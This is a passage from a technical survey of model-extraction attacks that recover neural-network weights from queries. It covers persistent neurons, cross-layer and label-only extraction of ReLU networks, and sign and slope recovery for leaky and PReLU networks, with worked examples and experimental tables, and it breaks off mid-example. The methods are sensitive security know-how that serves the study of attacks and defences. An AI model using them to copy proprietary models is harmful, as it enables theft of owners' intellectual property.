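Ito and colleagues define rare switching relative to a distribution of inputs and a threshold ε. A neuron is ε-dead if it is active with probability at most ε, and ε-persistent if it is inactive with probability at most ε. An attacker who can make N queries is unlikely to see such a neuron switch if ε is below 1/N.

Whether a neuron is persistent depends on the input distribution. The third neuron of g is persistent when x3 has a standard deviation of 1, but with a standard deviation of 10 it is inactive on 16% of inputs. Some neurons in deeper layers never switch, even with larger inputs. In a network without biases, multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies every hidden value by the same number, so no neuron changes state.

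To measure how switching depends on depth, Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer, five on handwritten digits (MNIST) and five on clothing images (Fashion-MNIST). The networks correctly classified 94.7% of the MNIST test images and 84.8% of the Fashion-MNIST ones. Using a billion normally distributed inputs, they estimated how often each neuron was active, then recorded the smallest probability of being active and the smallest probability of being inactive in each layer. Both fell roughly exponentially with depth. A neuron that never switched in the sample may still switch, with a probability too small for the sample to measure. The exponential trend was observed in these ten networks and is not a proven property of all deep networks.

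Neurons that rarely switch between active and inactive also yield few dual points. If a neuron is active with probability p, two random inputs put it in different states with probability 2p(1 − p). Ito and colleagues collected a million dual points and found that each neuron's share was roughly proportional to this probability. If the proportion were exact, a neuron that is active half the time would supply 250,000 times as many dual points as one that is inactive on one input in a million.

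### What a missing neuron does to the next layer

An attacker can safely leave out a dead ReLU neuron because it outputs zero on almost every input. A leaky neuron, however, passes on part of its value even when inactive. A persistent neuron passes its full value to the next layer, but without the neuron's dual points, the basic attack can't find its weights and has to treat its output as zero.

Suppose a neuron in the next layer has weights (2, −1, 3) on three hidden neurons, the third of which is persistent. Two steps along the next-layer neuron's critical hyperplane change the hidden values by (1, 5, 1) and (1, −1, −1). Neither step changes that neuron's value, since 2 − 5 + 3 = 0 and 2 + 1 − 3 = 0. The attacker can compute only the first two entries of each change, (1, 5) and (1, −1), and no nonzero pair of weights is perpendicular to both. The best fit is (1, −0.16), about 17° from the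 correct direction, (2, −1).

The error analysis by Ito and colleagues explains where this angle comes from. The attacker adds up the products of the visible changes in a matrix G̃, here with rows (2, 4) and (4, 26), and takes the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. The matrix that would give the right answer is

G = G̃ − ββᵀ / α

where α is the sum of the squared changes in the persistent neuron, and β is the sum of its changes multiplied by those of the visible neurons. In the example, α = 1 + 1 = 2 and β = (1 − 1, 5 + 1) = (0, 6). G then has rows (2, 4) and (4, 8), and multiplying it by (2, −1) gives zero, as it should. The attacker can't make this correction, because α and β depend on the weights of the persistent neuron.

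Ito and colleagues proved a bound on the angle θ between the estimated and correct directions:

tan θ ≤ |w·β| / (α + βᵀG⁺β) × √( Σ (q·β)² / (μ − λ)² )

Here w is the unit vector in the correct direction, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of G̃, and G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G. The sum runs over the nonzero eigenvalues μ of G and their eigenvectors q. The bound is 18.8° in the example. According to an equation in the proof, w·β is proportional to the missing weight (3 in the example). The error therefore disappears if the next neuron gives the persistent neuron a weight of zero, and otherwise it usually remains.

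Collecting more dual points doesn't remove the error caused by a missing persistent neuron. Ito and colleagues left out one persistent neuron in the ninth layer of networks with widths from 16 to 256, then estimated the weights of tenth-layer neurons from up to 50 dual points each. The error, measured as 1 − cos θ, fell at first and then levelled off. The final error fell with the width d, roughly as d^−1.12 for digits and d^−1.51 for clothing. This is close to the rate expected from random weights, since a typical entry in a unit vector has size 1/√d and the error depends on its square. But an attacker can't choose the width of the victim's network, and the error carries over into every later layer. The analysis also assumes that the attacker can still sort dual points by neuron, which a missing persistent neuron may prevent.

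### Recovering persistent neurons from the next layer

Ito and colleagues' solution, cross-layer extraction, uses the fact that a persistent neuron acts as if it had no ReLU. Suppose the persistent neuron in the example computes

h3 = z1 − 2 z2 + 4

where z1 and z2 are outputs of the layer before it. The critical hyperplane of the next neuron, 2 h1 − h2 + 3 h3 + b = 0, then becomes

2 h1 − h2 + 3 z1 − 6 z2 + 12 + b = 0

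The attacker can compute h1, h2, z1 and z2 for any input. In the space of these four numbers, the surface is flat and has the normal (2, −1, 3, −6). Its last two entries are a multiple of the persistent neuron's weights, (1, −2). The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Extract the layer's other neurons, including their signs.
2. At each dual point of a neuron in the next layer, combine the outputs of the extracted neurons with the outputs of the layer before them.
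3. Find dual points that lie on the same hyperplane in this larger space, and compute its normal.
4. Add the persistent neuron to the copy without a ReLU, and extract the next layer in the usual way.

The persistent neuron's sign and bias don't need a separate step. Without a ReLU, the next layer's weights can compensate for a wrong sign, and its bias can absorb the constant 12.

The third step needs a new test for whether dual points belong to the same neuron. Near each dual point, h1 and h2 are affine functions of z1 and z2. If h1 = z1 + z2 there, for example, the vector (1, 0, −1, −1) is perpendicular to every possible step, whichever neuron caused the bend. The usual rank test on two points would find such vectors and therefore match points from unrelated neurons. Ito and colleagues instead look for a vector v that is perpendicular to steps within the dual spaces, collected in a matrix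 L, but not to steps in general, collected in a matrix M. They maximise vᵀMv / vᵀLv, after adding a small constant to the diagonal of L for numerical stability.

If a layer has several persistent neurons, each neuron in the next layer reveals only a weighted sum of their weight vectors. With p persistent neurons, the attacker needs sums from at least p neurons in the next layer. The individual weight vectors remain unknown, but the copy can use the sums in their place. Without ReLUs, the next layer can recombine them. The number of independent sums also shows how many of the missing neurons are persistent and how many dead.

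The resulting copy matches the victim only while persistent neurons stay active and dead neurons stay inactive. With n persistent neurons and m dead ones, each with threshold ε, this holds with probability at least 1 − (n + m)ε. For 20 neurons in total and ε = 10^−9, the copy could differ on at most one input in 50 million. The guarantee covers only inputs drawn from the chosen distribution, so an input designed to switch one of these neurons could still make the copy's output differ.

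Ito and colleagues tested the method on digit classifiers with 64, 128 and 256 neurons per hidden layer, whose fourth layers had 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons respectively. Three dual points were enough to tell matching from non-matching groups in the two wider networks, and four were enough in the narrowest. In 30 repetitions for each width, the method found the right number of persistent neurons and recovered the space spanned by their weights with an angular error of about 10^−8. Testing every group of three would take a lot of computation, since 1,000 dual points form about 166 million triples but only half a million pairs. Ito and colleagues therefore suggest finding one reliable group and adding points to it one at a time. They describe both their attack and the original as "entirely theoretical", because they assume that the attacker can measure dual points without noise.

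### Are persistent neurons rare?

Earlier researchers knew about such neurons but thought they mattered little. According to Ito and colleagues, Canales-Martínez and colleagues mentioned that these neurons could occur but found none in their network with eight hidden layers, and Carlini and colleagues called them rare. Liu and colleagues observed neurons that were almost always active, but argued that an attacker doesn't need to identify them individually.

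Later tests on fairly shallow networks support the view that persistent neurons are rare. In September 2026, Ito and colleagues found none in four trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. Only four of the 320 hidden neurons were dead or active on at most 1% of inputs. The networks in the cross-layer tests had more persistent neurons, but those tests required networks with some, so they don't show how common such neurons are.

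The evidence for exponential complexity comes from the 20-layer networks, which are much deeper than any network that researchers have fully extracted from labels. Persistent neurons may well be rare at moderate depths but a serious obstacle in deeper networks. The claim of polynomial complexity would fail even if they were rare, because missing one can introduce errors into every later layer.

### Sorting dual points and finding the output layer

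Even when every neuron switches often, the attacker has to group the dual points by neuron. For n dual points and a layer of width d, comparing every pair takes time proportional to n² d³. Chen, Tang and colleagues reduce this to n d³ on average by assigning each dual point an approximate signature and comparing signatures with inner products. They rely on random vectors in many dimensions being nearly perpendicular. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so a much larger value between two signatures suggests that their dual points belong to the same neuron.

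Chen, Tang and colleagues report much shorter sorting times on a network with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons, and on a small convolutional network. Their method relies on neurons in practical networks learning distinct features, but Ito and colleagues found that weight vectors in trained networks tend to cluster in certain directions, so similar neurons might be harder to separate this way. Faster sorting also doesn't make it easier to find dual points for neurons that rarely switch.

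The method of Carlini and colleagues can't recover the output layer's weights, because that layer's neurons have no ReLU and therefore no critical hyperplanes or dual points. In *Extracting Some Layers of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Canales-Martínez and Santos (2025) give a method for this layer and faster methods for contractive layers, which have fewer neurons than the layer before. They applied these methods to networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that a full attack combining them with the earlier method would still be polynomial. This conclusion relies on the earlier method's assumption that dual points are easy to find.

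### A complete attack using only labels

In their September 2026 paper, Ito and colleagues extracted trained networks from start to finish using only labels. They replaced the distance vote for signs with a calculation that needs no further queries. Where a neuron is active, the normal of the decision boundary contains an extra multiple of its signature, so the cosine between the two tends to be further from zero. For neuron 1 of g, with signature (1, 2, 0), the cosines are:

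| Dual point | Cosine on inactive side | Cosine on active side |
|---|---|---|
| (0, ½, 0) | 0 | 0.98 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0.26 | 0.95 |

In trained networks, weight vectors cluster, which can also produce large cosines on the inactive side. Ito and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to directions where many of the layer's other signatures lie. They estimate that about 45 dual points per neuron should then separate the two sides clearly. On the digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, the new method correctly recovered 506 of 510 signs, compared with 337 for the distance vote on the same dual points. Checking that each normal is a combination of the signatures of active neurons corrected the other four. This comparison used exact signatures and exact copies of the earlier layers.

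The complete attack must also find the kind of weights that Liu and colleagues' attack missed, which come from neurons rarely or never active on the target neuron's critical hyperplane. If suitable dual points exist, the attacker can search for them by starting at a known dual point and moving along both the critical hyperplane and the decision boundary until the neuron whose weight is missing becomes active. This search relies less on chance, but undiscovered neurons in later layers can interrupt it.

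If no suitable dual point exists, cross-layer extraction can find the missing weight from the next layer. Suppose the attacker knows two of a neuron's three weights, (1, −2, ?), and recovers a multiple of the full weight vector, (3, −6, 12), from the next layer. The scale factor is 3, so the missing weight must be 4.

The table gives the results for networks with 784 inputs and 16 neurons in each hidden layer. Ito and colleagues measured agreement on 100,000 normally distributed inputs, not on images.

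| Network | Dual points | Queries | Hidden neurons recovered | Labels that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, four hidden layers | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 64 of 64 | 98.5% |
| Digits, six hidden layers | 400,000 | 106 billion | 93 of 96 | 99.9% |
| Clothing, four hidden layers | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 64 of 64 | 100% |
| Clothing, six hidden layers | 400,000 | 106 billion | 95 of 96 | 99.7% |

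The neurons the attack missed were dead or almost dead. Ito and colleagues suggest that these neurons and numerical errors may explain the remaining disagreements. Missing neurons can't explain the lowest score, because the attack recovered every neuron in that network.

Collecting dual points used almost all the queries, about 264,000 per point. The six-layer attacks used 20 times as many dual points as the four-layer ones, but Ito and colleagues chose these numbers in advance, so they don't show how fast the minimum number of queries grows with depth. The networks had no persistent neurons, so these attacks never had to recover one from noisy measurements.

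## What changes when the activation is leaky?

Leaky ReLU and PReLU multiply a negative input by a fraction s, often 0.01 in leaky ReLU, instead of setting it to zero. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced PReLU and used it to improve an image classifier with almost no extra computation. An attacker who sees raw outputs can still recover the weights from the kinks. But the sign tests used for ReLU no longer work, and each PReLU neuron adds an unknown slope. Chen and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2024 label-only attack, solved both problems for small networks in 2025.

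### A shallower kink

Suppose the three ReLUs in g become leaky ReLUs with slope s. At the critical point (1, 0, 1), everything except neuron 1 still cancels in the second difference. For a leaky activation σ,

σ(t) + σ(−t) = |t| − s|t| = (1 − s)|t|

so the second difference in direction v becomes

D(v) = c (1 − s) |a·v|

With s = 0.1, the readings along the three axes are 1.8, 3.6 and 0, instead of 2, 4 and 0. Along (1, 1, 0) the reading is 5.4, the sum of the first two, so the first two weights have the same sign. The signature is still (1, 2, 0). The attacker doesn't need to know s at this stage, because the factor 1 − s only changes the signature's scale, which is unknown anyway.

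The kink shrinks as s approaches 1. At s = 0.9 the readings are 0.2, 0.4 and 0, while the rounding errors stay about the same size, so the relative error is ten times as large as with a ReLU. At s = 1 the activation is a straight line and has no kink. Trained slopes are usually much lower than 0.9. In a 14-layer image classifier that He et al. trained with a separate slope for each channel, the average slope was 0.60 in the first layer, between 0.12 and 0.46 in the other convolutional layers, and about 0.07 in the fully connected layers. The factor 1 − s would then be about 0.4 in the first layer and 0.93 in the fully connected layers.

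A leaky activation can also create kinks that a ReLU network lacks. Biswas and colleagues describe a second-layer neuron whose input is σ(x) + 1. With a ReLU, this input is never below 1, so the neuron is always active. With a leaky ReLU whose slope is s for negative x, the input reaches zero at x = −1/s, which is −10 for s = 0.1 and −100 for s = 0.01. An attacker who searches far enough from the origin can therefore find some neurons that would be invisible in a ReLU network.

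### Why the sign tests fail

The preimage test works only if the output stays constant on one side. With s = 0.1, the forward step of (⅓, ⅓, 0) from (1, 0, 1) still raises g by 2, but the backward step now lowers it by 0.2, so the output changes on both sides.

The system-of-equations method has the same problem, because it identifies inactive neurons by their zero coefficients. At (0, 1, 0) the gradient of the leaky g is (1.9, 4.1, 1), which equals 2 (1, 2, 0) − 0.1 (1, −1, 0) + (0, 0, 1). This gradient alone doesn't determine whether the coefficient −0.1 comes from a neuron on its negative side with output weight −1 or from one on its positive side with output weight −0.1.

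The neuron wiggle compares two changes in output, so it doesn't need a silent side, but the contrast between the sides shrinks. The rates below are for steps from (1, 0, 1) along (1, 2, 0) and in the opposite direction:

| Slope | Change on the positive side | Change on the negative side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ReLU) | 11 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 10 |

Biswas and colleagues derive how much contrast remains in general. If a step changes the target neuron's input by κ and the other neurons' outputs change equally on both sides, the squared length of the layer's total change differs between the sides by

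(1 − s²) κ²

Compared with a ReLU, a slope of 0.1 reduces the difference by only 1%, while a slope of 0.9 reduces it by 81%. By this estimate, ordinary leaky ReLUs with a slope of 0.01 should hardly affect the wiggle.

Chen and colleagues ran the wiggle on eight PReLU networks, with 200 critical points per neuron and every earlier parameter supplied. Six of them are shown here:

| Network | Slopes | Wrong signs, first layer | Wrong signs, second layer |
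|---|---|---|---|
| 196-50-50-1 | 0 to 1 | 2 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| 196-50-50-1 | above 0.9 | 6 of 50 | 17 of 50 |
| 196-100-100-1 | 0 to 1 | 14 of 100 | 28 of 100 |
| 196-100-100-1 | above 0.9 | 18 of 100 | 31 of 100 |
| 250-200-200-1 | above 0.9 | 49 of 200 | 52 of 200 |
| 784-210-210-1 (digits 9 and 2) | above 0.9 | 29 of 210 | 48 of 210 |

On the last two networks, the same signs stayed wrong even with 2,000 and 4,000 critical points per neuron. With that many errors, correcting the signs by trial would take exponential time.

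The table only partly supports their claim that the slopes cause the errors. Where two networks have the same architecture, slopes above 0.9 added only two to four wrong signs per layer. The comparison includes no ReLU networks, so it doesn't show how many errors would remain at a slope of zero. The second layer is also the last hidden layer in all these networks, and the wiggle is unreliable there even with ReLUs.

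### Comparing the two sides

The failed preimage test suggests a remedy, which is to compare the sizes of the two changes in g. The forward step changed g by 2 and the backward step changed it by −0.2. The smaller size divided by the larger is 0.1, which is the slope, and the larger change is on the positive side.

Chen and colleagues' first method makes this comparison for one neuron at a time. The attacker picks a critical point of the neuron and samples inputs close to it, first on one side of the critical hyperplane and then on the other. For a layer of d neurons, d + 1 inputs per side are enough to write the local affine function as a combination of the values entering the layer's neurons. For the leaky g at (1, 0, 1), the gradients and their coefficients are:

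| Side of H1 | Gradient | Coefficients of the three signatures |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + 2 x2 > 1 | (1, 5, 1) | 2, −1, 1 |
| x1 + 2 x2 < 1 | (−0.8, 1.4, 1) | 0.2, −1, 1 |

Only the first coefficient changes. It is larger where x1 + 2 x2 − 1 is positive, so the signature (1, 2, 0) has the right sign, and the slope is 0.2 / 2 = 0.1. If the attacker had started with (−1, −2, 0), the coefficients would be −2 and −0.2, and the one with the larger magnitude, −2, would be on the side where the attacker's formula is negative. The attacker would then reverse the signature and get the same slope.

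### Why a slope below 1 fixes the sign

The rule that the larger coefficient marks the positive side depends on s being below 1. Without that limit, the sign of a PReLU neuron would have no answer. Write σ_s for a PReLU with slope s. For any s other than zero,

σ_s(t) = −s σ_(1/s)(−t)

If t is positive, −t is negative, so σ_(1/s)(−t) = −t/s, and multiplying by −s gives t. If t is negative, σ_(1/s)(−t) = −t, and multiplying by −s gives st. The owner of a network can therefore negate a neuron's weights and bias, replace its slope s by 1/s, and multiply its outgoing weights by −s, and every answer stays the same. In the leaky g, for instance,

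2 σ_0.1(x1 + 2 x2 − 1) = −0.2 σ_10(−x1 − 2 x2 + 1)

No query can show which version the owner stored. But if s must be between 0 and 1, then 1/s is above 1, so the version with the smaller slope has the correct sign.

Chen and colleagues leave removing the limit to later work, but it restricts an attacker less than it may seem to. A network with some slopes above 1 computes the same function as a network of the same shape in which those neurons are reversed and have slopes below 1. An attack that can extract the second network from its outputs therefore also produces a working copy of the first. *Breaking Slope and Structure Restrictions* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a symmetry of this kind, called flip-and-scaling, to lift the limit in label-only attacks.

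He and colleagues found that trained slopes rarely exceeded 1 in magnitude, but they did not constrain the slopes, so a slope could be negative. Chen and colleagues' formula takes the absolute value of the ratio, so it would turn a slope of −0.1 into 0.1. Keeping the sign of the ratio would avoid this.

Reversal isn't a general symmetry when every neuron has the same fixed slope, as with leaky ReLU, because the reversed neuron would need a different one. Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023), in *Expand-and-Cluster*, explain what goes wrong: ReLU and leaky ReLU are both the sum of a linear function and an even one, meaning one that takes the same value at t and −t. Reversing the neuron leaves the even part alone and changes only the linear part:

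σ_s(t) − σ_s(−t) = (1 + s) t

Other neurons can cancel this difference only by coincidence, as in Ramakrishnan's pair of ReLU networks. An attacker who knows s also has an easier test, since the ratio of the two coefficients must be either s or 1/s. With s = 0.01, the measured ratio would have to be off by a factor of about 100 for the attacker to choose the wrong side. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions* (Qi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) extended extraction to leaky ReLU, from both raw outputs and labels.

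### Turning slopes into weights

With the first method, the attacker can't refine a slope after measuring it. An error in a first-layer slope distorts the hidden values that the attacker uses to find the second layer, and the errors grow in later layers. The attacker can correct errors in weights by returning to the exact positions of the kinks, so Chen and colleagues' second method, neuron splitting, turns each slope into a weight.

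A PReLU is the sum of two simpler functions:

σ_s(t) = max(t, 0) + s min(t, 0)

In the copy, the attacker replaces each neuron with two neurons that receive the same input t. The first outputs max(t, 0) and the second outputs min(t, 0). If the original neuron had the outgoing weight w, the first gets w and the second gets sw. This leaves the function unchanged, but s is now part of a weight in the next layer.

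Suppose a second-layer neuron has the weights (2, −1, 3) on three first-layer neurons with slopes 0.1, 0.5 and 0.25. After splitting, it has six weights:

(2, −1, 3 | 0.2, −0.5, 0.75)

At any one input, only one neuron in each pair has a nonzero output, so a critical point gives three of the six weights, up to scale. The attacker might find (2, −1, 3 | ?, ?, ?) at a point where all three inputs are positive, and (?, 2, −6 | −0.4, ?, ?) at a point where the first is negative. The second and third entries are in the same ratio in both vectors, so the vectors probably belong to the same neuron. Dividing the second vector by −2 gives 0.2 for the first twin, so the slope of the first neuron is 0.2 / 2 = 0.1. Carlini and colleagues merged partial signatures in the same way for ReLU networks in 2020, but here the missing entries belong to twins.

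The attacker can also get the signs from these numbers. If they had the wrong sign for the first neuron's signature, its two weights would be −0.2 and −2, with the one larger in magnitude in the twin's place. The attacker can therefore extract the next layer before knowing the current layer's signs, then work out the signs and slopes with no queries beyond those used to extract the next layer's weights. On the eight networks where Chen and colleagues tested the wiggle, neuron splitting recovered every sign in both layers.

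### Complete attacks on PReLU networks

Chen and colleagues also ran both methods from start to finish, so each layer's extraction relied on the layers already recovered. The first set of networks was trained on random data. After the attack, Chen and colleagues used the true parameters to calculate the errors, which are upper bounds on the difference between the victim's outputs and the copy's.

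| Network | Queries, comparing sides | Worst error, comparing sides | Queries, splitting | Worst error, splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128-64-1 | 2^19.9 | 2^−29.3 | 2^19.3 | 2^−29.6 |
| 20-10-10-1 | 2^18.2 | 2^−12.4 | 2^15.5 | 2^−31.6 |
| 32-16-16-1 | 2^19.4 | 2^−0.9 | 2^16.4 | 2^−19.8 |
| 64-32-32-1 | 2^21.4 | 2^−5.2 | 2^18.6 | 2^−23.1 |

With one hidden layer, comparing sides and splitting did about equally well. Errors have no second hidden layer to spread to, and splitting can't refine the slopes because the attack doesn't refine the output layer's weights. With two hidden layers, splitting took six to eight times fewer queries and was far more accurate. In the 32-16-16-1 network, comparing sides gave first-layer slopes to within about two parts in a million, but the second-layer slopes were off by as much as 0.03, and the bound on the output error was above 0.5. With splitting,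 the worst slope error in the second layer was less than one part in ten million.

Next, they trained ten networks to tell apart pairs of handwritten digits, such as 0 and 1 or 8 and 9, and attacked them by splitting. Five had 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 40 to 60 neurons. Extracting each one took 2.4 to 4.5 million queries, and the worst error was at most about 4 × 10^−6. The other five had two hidden layers of 10 to 20 neurons and read images that Chen and colleagues had shrunk to 196 pixels. These took 510,000 to 670,000 queries each, and each network's worst error was between about 10^−8 and 4 × 10^−4.

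With full-size images and two hidden layers, the attack often failed. The refinement step didn't reduce the errors in some first-layer neurons, so the attack couldn't recover the second layer. Chen and colleagues saw the same failure in large ReLU networks when they ran the 2020 code, so the PReLUs probably weren't the cause. They found no feature common to the neurons responsible for the failure.

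None of the fully extracted PReLU networks had more than two hidden layers. Chen and colleagues' method, like the 2020 attack, sorts critical points by layer using the weight vectors that recur most often. Liu and colleagues found that in deep ReLU networks this filter also keeps neurons from deeper layers, and a leaky activation would not obviously prevent that.

### From scores back to raw outputs

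Many services return probabilities instead of raw outputs. A single output is usually converted with the sigmoid function, which the attacker can invert to recover the raw output ln(q / (1 − q)) from a score q. With several classes, the attacker can recover only the differences between raw outputs, by taking the logarithms of score ratios.

Those differences are enough because the last layer is linear. Subtracting the output weights and bias of class 1 from those of every class gives a network that outputs each class's difference from class 1 and has the same hidden layers as the victim. Chen and colleagues call this neuron fusion. The attacker extracts the adjusted network, whose scores are identical to the victim's.

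If the oracle returns only the m highest scores, an attacker searching along a line may see scores for classes 1 and 2 at one end and classes 3 and 4 at the other. The attacker then can't compare the difference between the same two scores at both ends. Chen and colleagues move the ends closer together until the oracle returns at least two of the same classes at both, and then search for kinks between them.

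They tested this on three networks with one hidden layer and ten classes, for every m from 2 to 10:

| Network | Queries | Worst error | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-16-10, random data | 2^23.2 to 2^25.0 | 2^−33.0 to 2^−30.8 | 2^−15.8 at m = 3 |
| 20-10-10, random data | 2^21.6 to 2^23.0 | 2^−34.5 to 2^−32.1 | failed at m = 2 |
| 784-10-10, digits | 2^19.4 to 2^21.3 | 2^−10.5 to 2^−9.8 | none |

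Hiding most of the scores gave little protection. Going from all ten scores to the top two raised the number of queries by a factor of 1.4 for the first network and 2.8 for the digit classifier. The larger increase came with the move from a raw output to scores. The 32-16-1 network with a raw output took about 2^15.6 queries, several hundred times fewer than the 32-16-10 network with all its scores, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

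The attack failed at m = 2 because, with only two scores, it could not reach some of the critical points needed to measure the slopes. Measuring a slope requires critical points on both sides of the neuron. For larger m, the attack picks two of the available scores at random. Chen and colleagues warn that always using the top two could make the attack on the 20-10-10 network fail for every m.

### The limit on widening networks

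In a 10-30-30-1 network, the attacker has to solve for each second-layer neuron's weights on 30 first-layer neurons. But the input has only ten dimensions, so steps from one critical point move the first layer's outputs in at most ten independent directions and give at most ten independent equations.

With ReLUs, if half of the first-layer neurons are inactive at the critical point, their weights drop out and only about 15 unknowns remain. That is still too many here, and Chen and colleagues confirmed that the 2020 code fails on this ReLU network. In a 10-15-15-1 network, a typical critical point would leave seven or eight unknowns, which ten equations can determine. With PReLUs, no weight drops out and all 15 unknowns remain. The attack on ReLU networks therefore starts to fail when a layer is more than about twice as wide as the narrowest one before it, while the attack on PReLU networks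 fails when the layer is any wider than that one. Neuron splitting doesn't help, because each pair still contributes one unknown at any given point.

In networks that don't widen, the same property helps the attacker. Biswas and colleagues proved that a leaky activation with a slope above zero never reduces the number of independent directions that reach it, whereas a ReLU can. In the 256-neuron ReLU network on which Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested sign recovery, an attacker could move the inputs to the later layers in only 68 directions. With leaky ReLUs and invertible weight matrices, all 256 would remain available at every depth. This would also remove the main reason Liu and colleagues found too few equations in deep layers. Rounding could still undermine this advantage, since a slope of 0.01 can shrink a direction by a factor of 100 at each layer, or 10^8 after four layers.

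For a network with one hidden layer and one output, the width limit on slope recovery is more than a weakness of the method. The kinks determine only the product w(1 − s) for each neuron, once the attacker has fixed the scale of its signature. Everything else about the slopes enters the output through a single linear function, whose gradient has as many entries as the network has inputs. With more neurons than inputs, different slopes can therefore give the same function. For one input and two neurons,

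σ_(1/2)(x) + σ_(1/2)(x − 1) = 1.25 σ_(3/5)(x) + 0.75 σ_(1/3)(x − 1) − 0.25

All four slopes are between 0 and 1, and the two sides are equal for every x. An attacker could still copy such a network perfectly, but could not learn which slopes the owner had trained. With several outputs or a second hidden layer, each neuron's slope affects more than one linear function, and the ambiguity can disappear. Chen and colleagues knew of no way around the width limit in 2025. Ma and colleagues have since extracted widening PReLU networks using only labels.

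## Can leaky networks be extracted from labels alone?

A leaky activation changes slope where its input crosses zero, so the decision boundary of a leaky network bends at critical hyperplanes, as a ReLU network's does. An attacker who sees only labels can therefore start with almost the same search for dual points, but sorting those points and finding signs and slopes need more care. Qi and colleagues describe their study as the first of leaky ReLU and the first label-only study of PReLU.

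### Bends and dual spaces

In g with slope 0.1, neuron 1 has these two dual points:

| Dual point | Normal where neuron 1 is negative | Normal where neuron 1 is positive | Dual direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, ½, −0.05) | (0.1, 0.5, 1) | (1.9, 4.1, 1) | (2, −1, 0.3) |
| (1, 0, 1) | (−0.8, 1.4, 1) | (1, 5, 1) | (2, −1, 3) |

The only direction perpendicular to both dual directions is (1, 2, 0), the same signature as with ReLUs. Biswas and colleagues proved that two different dual spaces of a first-layer neuron always determine its signature if the network has at least three inputs.

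When 64 of the 256 neurons in a deeper ReLU layer are inactive at both dual points, as in the earlier example, the pair leaves 64 weights unknown. With leaky neurons, the rank test gives 255 for a matching pair and 256 otherwise, and one matching pair can determine every weight, provided the attacker can move the previous layer's values in 256 independent directions.

Some of those directions may be too faint to measure. The ReLU version of the code that Biswas and colleagues used treats a singular value below 10^−4 as zero and requires the next one to exceed 10^−2. A slope of 0.01 can shrink a step of length 1 to 10^−2 in one layer and to 10^−4 in two, so a real direction can look like a missing one.

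### Signs and slopes

The distance vote relies on later neurons changing faster on the target neuron's positive side. The predicted ratio of speeds is √2 for a ReLU and √2 / √(1 + s²) for a leaky activation with slope s. Biswas and colleagues also model a later neuron with random weights and calculate how often it switches within a fixed distance on each side. The last column of the table uses their formula to give the number of independent trials that would guarantee 99% confidence in the sign. It assumes that the target and its neighbours change at rate 1 and that the later neuron starts at a value equal to the length of the walk.

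| Slope | Bend in g at neuron 1's dual point with x1 = 0 | Ratio of speeds | Sufficient trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ReLU) | 77° | 1.41 | 1,400 |
| 0.01 | 75° | 1.41 | 1,400 |
| 0.5 | 12° | 1.26 | 3,100 |
| 0.9 | 1.7° | 1.05 | 75,000 |

At the usual leaky slope of 0.01, the vote should work about as well as it does for a ReLU. At 0.9, the bend itself is hard to detect, and the vote is based on little evidence. In the cosine test that Ito and colleagues developed for ReLU networks, the difference between the two sides would also shrink as the slope rises. At the dual point used in the table, the cosines on the two sides are 0 and 0.98 for a ReLU, 0.44 and 0.98 for a slope of 0.1, and 0.94 and 0.95 for a slope of 0.9.

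The leak also offers evidence that neither test uses. Chen and colleagues read a neuron's sign and slope from raw outputs by comparing its coefficient on the two sides of its hyperplane. Labels give normals without their lengths, but the other neurons in the layer can supply the missing scale. Suppose the attacker measures the two normals at (0, ½, −0.05) as (1, 5, 10) and (1.9, 4.1, 1), and writes each as a combination of the three signatures:

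| Side of H1 | Measured normal | Coefficients | Coefficients after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + 2 x2 < 1 | (1, 5, 10) | 2, −1, 10 | 0.2, −0.1, 1 |
| x1 + 2 x2 > 1 | (1.9, 4.1, 1) | 2, −0.1, 1 | 2, −0.1, 1 |

Neurons 2 and 3 don't switch here, so their coefficients must agree on both sides. Dividing the first row by 10 makes them agree and leaves neuron 1 with coefficients of 0.2 and 2. The slope is the ratio of these, 0.1, and the positive side is where x1 + 2 x2 exceeds 1. A single dual point is enough, but the attacker must already know every signature in the layer and be able to move the layer's inputs in as many directions as the layer has neurons. Weak votes are therefore a less serious obstacle in a network that doesn't widen, as long as the attacker can measure the normals precisely.

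### Slopes above 1 and widening layers

Ma and colleagues' label-only attack works on PReLU networks with slopes above 1 and on expansive ones, which they say earlier attacks couldn't handle.

For the slopes, they use the flip-and-scaling symmetry. If the copy may use any positive slope, the attacker can compensate for a reversed neuron by inverting its slope and rescaling its outgoing weights, so either sign works. The same method would work against a leaky ReLU network if the attacker built the copy from PReLUs, some with slope 100 in place of 0.01. It fails for a plain ReLU, whose slope of zero has no inverse, so there the attacker has to find the sign.

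Widening layers cause a different problem. Ma and colleagues found that the internal states of an expansive PReLU network obey linear constraints, and they derived the exact number of them. A small example shows how a constraint of this kind can arise. Take a network with two inputs and three first-layer neurons, which receive

z1 = x1, z2 = x2, z3 = x1 + x2

Whatever the attacker submits, z3 equals z1 + z2. An attacker who doesn't know the slopes can record the positive and negative parts of each value separately, as in neuron splitting. With z⁺ = max(z, 0) and z⁻ = min(z, 0), the six numbers always satisfy

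z1⁺ + z2⁺ − z3⁺ + z1⁻ + z2⁻ − z3⁻ = 0

The vector n = (1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, −1) is therefore perpendicular to every possible step, whichever neuron caused the bend. A rank test would find n even for unrelated dual points. If w holds the six weights of a second-layer neuron, w + t n fits all of that neuron's dual points equally well for any t, so collecting more points doesn't remove the ambiguity.

In this example, another second-layer neuron resolves the ambiguity, because both neurons receive values that have passed through the same three slopes. Let the slopes be 0.1, 0.5 and 0.25, and let the two neurons have the split weights

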